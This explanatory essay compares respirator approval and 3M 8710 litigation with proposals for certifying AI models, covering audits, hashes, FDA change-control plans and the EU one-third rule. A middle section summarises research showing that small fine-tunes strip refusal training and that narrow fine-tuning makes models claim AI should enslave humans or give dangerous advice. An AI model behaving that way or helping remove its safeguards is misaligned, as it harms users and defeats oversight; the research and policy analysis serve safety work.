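The memos mostly describe masks that did not meet the approved specification, which looks more like a manufacturing defect than the design defect he took the suits to be about. Approval is weak evidence against a manufacturing defect claim, because NIOSH tested samples of the 8710 in 1972, not the masks that left the factory in October 1973.

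Conley's ruling only sent the case to a jury. He did not find the 8710 defective, and he warned that winning would not be easy for the families. They still had to prove that Kilty and Spatz wore the masks as instructed, that the excess resistance materially increased the asbestos they breathed, and that this increase was a substantial cause of their cancer.

Kilty's work history shows how hard the last step could be. She joined the factory in 1955, but it did not make masks compulsory in her department until 1972. Suppose that the air always held 20 fibres per cubic centimetre, that she wore no mask for 17 years, and that she then wore an 8710 for six. Her exposure, multiplying fibres by years, would be:

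without a mask: 17 × 20 = 340

with a mask that cut exposure tenfold: 6 × 2 = 12

with a mask that cut it only fivefold: 6 × 4 = 24

In this example the defect adds 12 to a total of 364, or about 3%. The real levels may have been very different, but 3M could make this kind of argument against anyone who had worked for years before getting a mask.

### A safer mask or a different product?

The Mississippi workers who sued over the Moldex N95 challenged its design. Judge Dal Williamson ruled that a reusable rubber mask, a full facepiece and a hood supplied with fresh air were different products, not safer alternatives.

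Schwartz and Silverman defend the decision with an example from the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski. Someone who falls off a bicycle may argue that it should have had longer handlebars, because riders would accept them. But a court that required a third wheel would be condemning all bicycles, since a tricycle is a poor substitute for most riders. Courts almost always refuse to condemn a whole category of lawful products.

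The comparison works less well for respirators. Cyclists choose their bicycles, but employers usually choose workers' masks, so respect for consumer choice is a weaker reason to protect the product. The price difference is also smaller than it looks. At the prices in the Mississippi cases, and not counting filters and cleaning, a rubber mask would pay for itself in about six weeks of work if the worker would otherwise use a new N95 every day.

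The workers' evidence had other weaknesses. Their experts did not identify any change that would let a user check the N95's seal. They also said the employer should not have used disposable masks in so much dust, which suggests the employer chose the wrong type of mask. Employers may have made the same mistake in many respirator cases, but that does not help a worker whose only realistic claim is against the manufacturer.

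By Williamson's reasoning, a jury in Mississippi could not exclude every disposable mask from asbestos work, as OSHA did in 1986. Schwartz and Silverman think this is right. They want regulators to decide for everyone whether workers should lose access to a type of protective equipment. This is reasonable as long as regulators review their decisions, but NIOSH kept the silica dust test for years after it had good evidence against the test.

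### Juries disagreed about the 8710

In April 2018, less than two months before Conley's ruling, a jury in Knott County, Kentucky, awarded $67.5 million to two brothers, Leslie and Michael Cox. They were former coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, and they blamed the 8710. According to *Ky. jury awards $67.5 million to miners* (2018), which summarises a report by Bill Estep of the Lexington Herald-Leader, the jury decided that an ordinarily prudent company would not have sold the mask and that 3M had acted recklessly. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the verdict form described the mask as "defective and unreasonably dangerous".

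Punitive damages made up $62.5 million of the award, more than twelve times the amount for the brothers' pain and suffering. The jury evidently disapproved of 3M's conduct as well as its mask. But it put most of the blame for the illnesses on the miners, 60% for one and 70% for the other, according to Bloomberg Law's *3M Hit With $67.5M Jury Verdict in Black Lung Suit* (2018).

Other juries sided with 3M. In King County, Washington, a former shipyard insulation worker with mesothelioma, who had used the 8710 from 1972 to 1980, asked for more than $11 million. After a three-week trial, the jury found no defect in the design or the warnings, according to *3M Trial Team Secured Complete Defense Verdict in Products Liability Case*, an account by Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, the law firm that led 3M's defence. MG+M, another defence firm, reports that a jury in Salyersville, Kentucky, took about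 two and a half hours to find no defect in the 8710s that a coal miner said he had used.

3M also won two asbestos trials in 2018, as it told investors in a quarterly filing, 3M's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2020).

| Trial | Dust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, February 2018 | Asbestos | 3M won |
| Knott County, Kentucky, April 2018 | Coal | $67.5 million for two miners |
| Massachusetts, December 2018 | Asbestos | 3M won |
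| King County, Washington, during the pandemic | Asbestos | No defect in design or warnings |
| Salyersville, Kentucky | Coal | No defect |

The Knott County and Salyersville juries considered the same mask, the same dust and the same state's law, but reached opposite conclusions. Approval cannot explain the difference, because the 8710 had federal approval in both cases. NIOSH's decision applies nationwide, but one jury's verdict on whether a mask is defective does not bind the next jury, so a manufacturer may have to defend one approved design dozens of times.

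3M had won 19 of the 20 respirator cases that went to a jury over more than two decades, according to its filing for the second quarter of 2026 (3M, 2026). The Knott County verdict appears to be the exception. This record suggests that claims against respirator manufacturers are hard to prove, but it overstates the strength of 3M's position because a company can settle the cases it expects to lose, so that only the others reach a verdict.

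3M's record also does not show how much the approval helped. In the filing, 3M attributes its success to masks that work when used as intended and to claimants' failure to show that the masks caused their illness. A jury can reject a claim because the worker rarely wore the mask, without deciding whether NIOSH was right to approve it.

### What should the manufacturer have told people?

Even a well-designed respirator may need a warning, sometimes for someone other than the wearer. Leo Macias looked after tools and equipment at a Seattle shipyard, where he cleaned respirators that other people had worn around asbestos. He developed mesothelioma and sued the respirator manufacturers for not warning him about the dust on the used respirators. The manufacturers replied that they had not made or sold the asbestos.

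In *Macias v. Saberhagen Holdings* (2012), the Washington Supreme Court let his claim go ahead. A respirator that works properly collects asbestos, and somebody has to clean a reusable one, so the danger came from ordinary use of the manufacturers' own products. The court did not decide whether their warnings were inadequate.

Approval is weaker evidence in a case like this because NIOSH's filter and resistance tests concern the wearer. A respirator could pass them all and still endanger the person who cleaned it. NIOSH also reviews the instructions, but a manufacturer would have to show that NIOSH had considered this danger.

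A warning claim can also turn into a design claim. Kilty's lawyers said the only useful warning on the 8710 would have been that it did not protect anyone against asbestos and did not meet NIOSH's standards. They acknowledged that this meant 3M should not have sold the mask for that purpose, so Conley did not consider the warnings separately.

West Virginia sued 3M in 2003, and one part of the case accuses the company of making misleading statements to buyers about the 8710. A judge began hearing that part without a jury in January 2025, and the trial was still going at intervals in mid-2026, according to 3M. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The state counts each sale as a violation, and its expert estimates that 3M sold more than five million respirators in West Virginia during the relevant period. That would put the theoretical maximum penalty at about $25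 billion. 3M disputes the estimate and the method of counting, denies that its marketing was misleading, and says the state sued too late.

Another manufacturer, American Optical, agreed to pay West Virginia $12 million to settle similar allegations, according to WV Daily News' *Attorney General Morrisey Announces Multimillion-Dollar Settlement with American Optical Corporation* (2025). In April 2026, a federal court dismissed the state's second suit against 3M, over a newer mask called the 8210, and refused to reopen it in June.

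Legal claims over advertising are a particular risk for a company with an approved product, because approval covers only certain uses. A manufacturer that exaggerates what its mask can do cannot rely on NIOSH's approval to show that its advertising was true.

### Settlements and the claims that remain

3M appealed against the Knott County verdict but settled before the appeal court ruled, so no higher court decided whether the evidence justified the verdict. 3M (2020) told investors that in 2019 it paid $340 million to resolve that case and most of the other coal-dust suits in Kentucky and West Virginia.

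The number of claims has risen since then but is still far below the hundreds of thousands of the early 2000s. The table's figures come from 3M's 2020 and 2026 filings. They leave out claims against Aearo, a company 3M bought in 2008. A minority of the claims they include are over asbestos in other 3M products.

| Date | People with pending claims | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,688 | $581 million |
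| December 2025 | About 3,700 | $473 million |
| June 2026 | About 4,000 | $456 million |

The money is meant to cover legal costs and future claims until about 2050, so dividing it by the number of current claimants would not give the average cost of a claim. But 3M expects the average claim to cost more than in the past, because more claimants are seriously ill than in the early 2000s, when most were not.

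MSA, the other large manufacturer in many of these cases, has left the litigation. In January 2023 it sold the subsidiary responsible for its old dust claims to a joint venture of two financial companies and contributed $341.2 million in cash (MSA Safety 2026, *Contingencies*). The buyer added $35 million and took over the claims. An outside adviser judged that the subsidiary had enough money. If the adviser was wrong, sick workers may find it harder to collect, because the buyer has agreed to protect MSA against these claims.

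Many workers lose because they sue too late. In November 2025 the West Virginia Supreme Court rejected the claims of seven coal miners under the state's two-year time limit, as Legal Newsline reported. The miners said they did not know their respirators might be to blame until they spoke to lawyers. The court held that the time limit can start once a person knows, or should know, that he is ill and has reason to investigate the cause, even if he does not know a product was defective. In one case the miner should have known as early as 1998, according to Insurance Journal's *Coal Miners’ Respirator Claims Barred by Statute of Limitations* (2025).

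This defence does not depend on approval, and it may defeat more claims than approval does. It disadvantages people with slowly developing diseases, who may know for years that dust made them ill before they have any reason to suspect the mask.

3M also says some of the recent claims are baseless. In 2025 it sued three lawyers who had filed more than 850 claims against it in 18 months, accusing them of conspiring to overwhelm it with questionable cases. Starkey (2026) reports in *Federal judges rules RICO case brought by mask maker 3M* that a federal court has allowed the suit to continue. The decision does not establish that the accusations are true.

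### Did a lower limit ever make a manufacturer liable?

None of these judges or juries held a manufacturer liable merely because a regulator later lowered an exposure limit. The Wisconsin evidence covered masks made between 1972 and 1978, and the Washington shipyard worker stopped using the 8710 in 1980, so both cases concerned use before OSHA's 1986 asbestos rule. The Cox brothers' case was about coal dust, which that rule did not cover. Settlements are less informative, because a company does not have to disclose which argument led it to settle.

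Kilty's lawyers mentioned that the 8710 eventually went out of use against asbestos to support their claim that the mask had been unsuitable from the start. A later limit can help a claimant indirectly in this way, particularly if the regulator relied on evidence that the manufacturer had known about for years. The claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the product, or with what the manufacturer said about it, when it was sold.

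Having met the standards of the time protects a manufacturer less under pollution law. 3M faces many lawsuits over PFAS, long-lasting chemicals it used to make, and in 2024 the federal government designated two of them as hazardous substances under its clean-up law. 3M warns investors that such changes could increase its liability even for things it did before it stopped making the chemicals, particularly "where legal defenses rely on regulatory thresholds that may change over time". Because the chemicals are still in the soil and water, regulators can apply today's limits to them and order a clean-up. A worker's exposure through a mask in 1975 is over, so a court can judge only whether the mask was good enough when 3M sold it.

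## What would an AI approval cover, and would it survive fine-tuning?

A respirator's certificate refers to a set of drawings, so an inspector can check whether a mask matches the approved design. An AI product is harder to define. A chatbot's behavior depends on the trained model, the instructions and software a company adds, and the people who maintain them. A regulator would have to choose which of these to approve. Fine-tuning complicates this choice because a little further training can change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover.

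### What would take the place of the drawings?

The nearest equivalent is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, can identify them. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so if a regulator and a hospital calculate the same hash, they can be practically certain that they have the same weights.

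A model is easier to certify than a mask in one respect, because copies of a weights file don't vary the way masks do as they come off the production line. A regulator that tested one copy would not have to worry about a bad batch.

But a hash shows only that something has changed, not whether the change matters. Companies often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which produces a new hash even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. Training the model to give dangerous advice also produces a new hash, so somebody still has to test the new version to find out which kind of change it was.

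The weights are also only one part of the product.

| Part | What it does | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to an input | The developer or a customer trains the model further |
| System instructions | Tell the model what role to play and what to avoid | An employee edits a few lines of text |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | The operator adjusts them or switches them off |
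| Connected tools | Let the model search the web, run code or send email | The operator or user connects another one |
| Developer's procedures | Govern testing, security and the response to incidents | Managers rewrite them, or staff stop following them |

NIOSH approves only complete respirators, because a good filter does little in a mask that leaks. The same reasoning supports approving the complete AI product, because a model that can only write text poses different risks from the same model with access to a company's email and bank account.

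Software around the model can also make it more capable without changing its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, gives the example of a program that runs a model on the same problem many times and submits only the most successful answer.

The more a regulator includes in an approval, the sooner the approval goes out of date. A company might leave the weights alone for months but edit the system instructions every week. If the approval covered the exact wording of the instructions, the company would need permission for every edit. But if it covered only the weights, the company could switch off the filters and still call the model approved.

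A developer also has many versions in use at once. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies run cheaper and more expensive models side by side, let some versions use more computing power per answer, and give particular customers versions with different safeguards. They warn auditors against judging the whole company from a test of one component. In their view, risk also depends on how the company governs itself and secures its computers, and even an unreleased model can cause harm.

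### Approving a model for stated uses

*Certified Safe* proposes approving the model itself, rather than the products that companies build on it. It takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each type of aircraft. The approval would cover only models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model had reached in 2024.

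The regulator would first decide whether training could begin. While the developer trained the model, the two would agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model met each one. Aviation requirements can be very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% during part of the take-off. *Certified Safe* recommends making AI requirements as concrete as possible but says early ones would have to be more general, because regulators would have little experience and nobody understands the models well.

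If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card listing the conditions under which the developer could use the model or offer it to others. Any other deployment would be illegal. The card could require outside monitoring, a shutdown procedure or secure data centres, which an approval of the weights alone would not cover. A model meant only for the developer's own trusted staff might face fewer requirements on bias than one meant for the public.

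A developer whose model failed a requirement could change the model or narrow its planned use. Narrowing the use would usually be easier. If the developer fine-tuned the model during the review, it would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests it had already done.

*Certified Safe* proposes more lenient rules after a model's release. Developers often fine-tune a released model to fix a newly discovered safety problem, and the proposal would require them only to notify the regulator. The model would normally stay in use while the regulator or developer repeated some of the tests, depending on how significant the change was. This is reasonable because waiting for permission could leave a known fault in place. But the same fine-tuning would get less scrutiny after release than before it, even though far more people would be using the model. Under NIOSH's stricter rule, a respirator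 manufacturer needs permission even to correct a fault.

The MONITOR Act, a bill now before Congress, would require approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime for advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing and could block dangerous models, but would rely on independent organisations for verification. Hashim and his co-authors think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

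The bill has two rivals, and none of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would catch a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research, which a check at release would miss. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Any law of this kind has to settle when an updated model counts as a new one. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act partly did this by adding up the computation used to train and modify a model. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training and "any subsequent substantial modification". A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross that threshold if a substantial modification used another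 2 × 10^25. But a model already above the threshold stays there after any change, so the total cannot be used to decide whether a particular change calls for new tests.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies using confidential information. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. It would also define a material change, meaning one important enough to require a new evaluation. A company could still change its product, but after a material change the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate pending a review. Certificates could also expire after a fixed time.

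Unlike a respirator manufacturer, the company could change the model first and deal with the certificate afterwards. That avoids a long wait, but people might rely on the changed model before anyone outside the company had examined it. Much would depend on whether hospitals, insurers and other customers stopped using a model when its certificate was downgraded.

The auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new models at release, and monitor the models' behaviour automatically and continuously. Brundage and colleagues expect some of the auditors' conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

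The main gap in the proposal is the definition of a material change. The proposal acknowledges that experts have not yet agreed on what should trigger recertification, for example how much more capable a model must become. If the threshold were too low, auditors would spend their time on trivial updates, and if it were too high, certificates would stay in force for models that had changed considerably.

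Cost makes this more than a question of wording. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the most basic kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take anything from several weeks to a few months. Suppose that a company updated its model every month and needed a new basic audit each time:

12 × $300,000 = $3.6 million a year, at the lower estimate

A large developer could afford that, although the N95 manufacturer that wanted a second filter material paid NIOSH only $1,750. But an audit might not finish before the next update. Auditors could save time by repeating only the tests that a change was likely to affect, if they could tell which ones those were.

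A certificate is also of little use if the company runs a different model from the one it showed the auditor. In the most basic audits, auditors would largely have to take the company's word that the models were the same. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more, auditors would check that the output of both models had the same distinctive statistical patterns. Reliable protection against a company determined to deceive its auditors would need hardware checks that were not yet feasible in January 2026.

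Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will soon have to decide how long their findings remain valid.

Another approach is to certify a particular use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a blueprint by a single engineer, proposes a certificate for a combination of six things: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the shutdown controls and the intended use. The certificate would carry a digital signature and an expiry date, and an authority could revoke it. A hospital could check by computer whether it had permission to use a system for a given task.

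This covers much more of what can go wrong than an approval of the weights alone. Saparning would also use hashes to stop anyone from quietly altering the evidence behind a decision. However, unaltered evidence does not prove that the hospital still runs the system as described, or that a doctor still reviews its advice. The scoring scale also needs to be reversed, because it defines risk as expected harm but approves a system only if its risk score is high enough.

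*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A regulator might first allow a drone to fly only over the countryside in daylight, then allow flights at night or over towns if it performed well. If its performance got worse, the regulator could withdraw some permissions.

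A language model's weights usually change only when a developer or customer trains it again, not when people use it, so the regulator has a definite event to respond to. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a single approval suits AI badly because AI systems constantly learn and evolve, which is true of some robots but usually not of language models.

### How little fine-tuning can change a model

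Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model their products or preferred style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how this affects safety in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Both developers had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had another model grade the answers.

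Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples meant to undermine its safety training cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of the requests that it gave clearly harmful answers to from less than 2% to nearly 90%. An automatic grader makes some mistakes, but too few to explain so large an increase.

A second result matters more for certification. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers of the kind many developers use. The share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. A company could therefore weaken an approved model's safeguards without intending to or knowing it had.

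One explanation is that safety training can be shallow. Qi and colleagues later found that it mainly affected the first few words of a model's answer, where a refusal normally begins. Small changes from further training can therefore disrupt this effect.

These models are now old, and the experiments mostly concerned a single behaviour, refusal. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions.

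On eight questions that the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would notice anything wrong. But a safety test limited to the quality of the model's code would have missed the problem.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model did not develop the wider problem. An inspector who read only the code in the two sets of training data could not have told which one would cause it.

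Other groups soon reproduced the effect with much smaller changes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned openly available models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned, meaning they went against human interests or values. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In a larger model, the researchers produced it by training one very small add-on and leaving almost all of the weights unchanged.

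A small amount of training can also repair the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. It also identified patterns of activity inside the model that became stronger when the model was misaligned. Checking for these patterns might one day be quicker for inspectors than asking thousands of test questions.

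Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their work in *Nature* in January 2026, as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They found that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Greater capability does not seem to protect models, and some of the more capable ones in these experiments were affected more.

Not every fine-tune makes a model dangerous. When Betley and colleagues used 500 of their examples instead of 6,000, the effect was much weaker, and fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. But a certifier cannot reliably predict the result from the size or apparent subject of a fine-tune. An approval based on tests of the original weights is therefore weak evidence about a fine-tuned version until somebody repeats at least some of the tests on it.

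### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained, and adds duties to assess and reduce risk for the most powerful models. Someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it suggested that a modification counts as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

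Take a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a company that fine-tunes it with 10^21:

the line: 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25

the fine-tune as a share of the line: 10^21 ÷ 10^25 = 1/10,000

The company is nowhere near becoming the provider under this test. Yet 10^21 operations is a substantial fine-tune compared with those in the experiments. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters and that somebody trains it once on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each:

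6 × 100 billion × 1.8 million = about 10^18 operations

That is about a thousandth of the company's fine-tune and a ten-millionth of the threshold. A data set of roughly this size was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave.

The rule makes more sense as a test of who should take on a provider's paperwork. It is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small businesses from documenting a model they did not build. Large amounts of training also tend to produce large gains in capability. If a modifier meets the test, its duties cover only the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test at first.

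A regulator could best decide whether an approval still holds by making the modifier run a short, standard set of safety tests on each new version. This would cost much less than a full review, though it would miss problems that the tests did not cover. The regulator should not use the one-third rule, because it would leave nearly every fine-tuned model, including the ones in these experiments, with the original's certificate. A strict hash rule would be too sensitive, because it would end the approval after any change at all.

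### When the user alters the product

Respirator users can alter their masks too. A worker might cut a strap, tape over a valve or fit a filter from another manufacturer, even though the label forbids it. NIOSH cannot stop this. The altered mask is no longer the approved product, but the design stays approved for everyone else.

An AI certificate could work the same way. If a bank fine-tuned an approved model, the developer would keep its approval for the original and the bank's version would have none. This is practical for respirators because OSHA requires employers to use approved equipment, so someone other than the manufacturer has a reason to check. A health regulator could likewise require hospitals to use approved versions and test any they had altered. Liability for harm caused by an altered model is a separate question.

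The comparison with respirators is less reassuring when the person altering the model does not want to follow the rules. Cutting a mask's strap ruins one mask and mostly endangers the wearer, whereas a model fine-tuned to help with fraud endangers other people and can be copied any number of times. A supervisor can also see a cut strap, but a fine-tuned model may seem normal until a particular prompt reveals the change.

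### Fixed versions and hosted access

Supporters of fixed approval can reply that most of this is avoidable. Many companies never give customers their models' weights. They host the models themselves, and customers send requests over the internet. Developers already offer dated versions that stay the same while newer ones come out, so a hospital can keep using the version it has tested. The developer could register each version's hash with a regulator, along with the system instructions and filter settings, and keep a record of every change.

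A developer that hosts its model has more control than a respirator manufacturer. Once 3M sold a mask, it could not see how anyone wore it. The developer can see how customers use the model, keep the filters on, correct a fault for everyone at once, and decide whether customers may fine-tune the model.

A host that allows fine-tuning has to test the results. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, without having the weights. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers prevented theft but did not stop a customer from changing how its copy behaved. A host could run safety tests on every fine-tuned version before letting the customer use it, much as NIOSH reviews a new filter material, but within hours instead of months.

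A regulator would also need to confirm that the company was running the version it had registered. *Certified Safe* calls this one of the hardest enforcement problems, since a company could submit one model and deploy another. An inspector with access to the company's servers could calculate the deployed model's hash there. Without that access, the inspector would have to compare outputs statistically, which may not reveal a small change.

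Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for regular retesting after release, using the latest software and techniques. Old versions also cost money to keep running, so a developer may stop offering the one a hospital has tested. The hospital would then have to move to a newer version, even if no one had approved it for the same use.

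### Open weights

These controls largely fail when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A hash still lets an honest user confirm that a copy is genuine before installing it in a clinic. But people can fine-tune copies on their own computers without anyone else knowing. They can also leave out the filters, which are usually separate programs. Withdrawing the model later would not remove the copies that people already had.

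Some lawmakers still want the same approval rules to apply to open-source models. A 2025 bill would bar companies from deploying the most powerful models, "including open-source release", unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. With the weights, government evaluators could fine-tune the model themselves and see how its behaviour changed.

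The most useful test for an open model is probably the one *Certified Safe* recommends, in which evaluators use whatever methods future users will have, including fine-tuning. The regulator would then be approving everything that people could readily turn the model into, and a later fine-tune would surprise the regulator only if it went further than the evaluators had.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then compared it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could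 do in biology. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the models.

The result depended on how good OpenAI's researchers were at fine-tuning and on what was known in 2025. A later group with better data might get more capability from the same weights. The company could respond by tightening its filters if it hosts the model, but for an open-weight model the regulator has to account for future improvements in fine-tuning before release.

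Some safety properties may survive fine-tuning better than refusals do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text about biological threats from the training data. Prompting alone cannot extract information that a model never learned. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training. Filtering did not reduce their other abilities.

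A regulator could reasonably give this kind of protection more weight when approving an open model, because users would need far more data and effort to undo it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protected only against people who did not already have that information.

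## Can changes to an AI system be approved in advance?

A regulator can approve a change before anyone makes it, if the manufacturer describes the change and commits to a test that the new version must pass. The FDA does this for medical AI through a predetermined change control plan. NIOSH allows something similar on a small scale when it accepts a drawing that lets a factory either weld or staple a mask's straps. But both ways of attaching the straps already exist when NIOSH reviews the drawing, whereas the FDA authorises new versions of software before anyone has trained them.

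### What the FDA authorises

A medical device manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, much as a respirator manufacturer has to go back to NIOSH under section 84.35. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, under which a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an inadequate product approved by promising to improve it later.

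The law also prevents manufacturers from relying on unreviewed changes to get other products cleared. A manufacturer on the 510(k) route that claims equivalence to a device with a plan may compare its own device only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with versions changed under the plan.

The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Both versions call for the same three parts:

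- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. In its 2024 text, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether staff or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
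- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together, since one change may affect another.

The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan is. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be selling an unlawful device, and the FDA could seek to seize the device or get a court order against the company.

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

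One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new images so that it catches more misplaced tubes. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so suppose the original version catches 85% of misplaced tubes, and the plan allows a new version if the manufacturer can show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%. Suppose the plan also requires the new version to wrongly flag no more than 10% of correctly placed tubes. Without this limit, the software could catch every misplaced tube by flagging every X-ray.

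The company collects X-rays from several hospitals and sets some aside for testing. The test images should generally come from hospitals that supplied none of the training images, because a model can learn the quirks of one hospital's machines and then do badly elsewhere. Experts use the method in the protocol to decide which tubes are misplaced. The company then retrains the model and tests it on the reserved images.

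Whether the new version passes depends partly on how many images there are. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach 90%:

376 caught out of 400 misplaced tubes = 94%, lower end about 91%: pass

94 caught out of 100 misplaced tubes = 94%, lower end about 87%: fail

If the new version passes, the company releases it without a new submission to the FDA, updating the label and telling users what has changed. If it fails, the company must record the failure and drop the change, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, in which case it may test again.

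The company also has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If it compared only with the previous one, and each version could be one percentage point worse, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule.

Retraining can make a model worse at what it used to do well. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, explain that manufacturers often cannot retrain from scratch, because privacy law has forced them to delete some of the old images or because the computing would cost too much. If they continue training on new images alone, the model may adapt to those and lose some of what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to keep a sample of old images and mix them with the new ones.

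Under a plan, a manufacturer can get an inadequate version through testing by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate version 2.5% of the time, and the manufacturer tries twelve such versions in a year, each on fresh test images. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. A regulator could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a stricter pass mark after each failure.

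### What a plan does not cover

A plan cannot change what the device is for. The FDA also considers most changes to the device's stated patients or conditions too hard to judge in advance, though it may allow a few.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Claiming that the software can now predict instability before it starts |
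| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, if the company checks the results against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining that makes it more accurate overall | Claiming better performance in a particular group of children |

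The ventilator case is the strictest. The plan included the change, which might well have been an improvement. But the FDA had agreed to it only on the condition that the company carry out the test it had promised, and the company could not do so.

In the X-ray example, the company could not add a feature that spots a collapsed lung, even if it trained the software on the same images and the new feature worked as well as the original one. The FDA would want to review the new use first.

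### Do manufacturers update their devices?

A model trained on old images gradually becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. Plans for changes, approved in advance, are meant to solve this problem. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of AI devices approved by the FDA had reported an update with new data. They blame the cost and delay of getting each update approved. Europe had similar delays. In July 2023, only seven of 35 organisations that check medical devices there were offering audits within a year.

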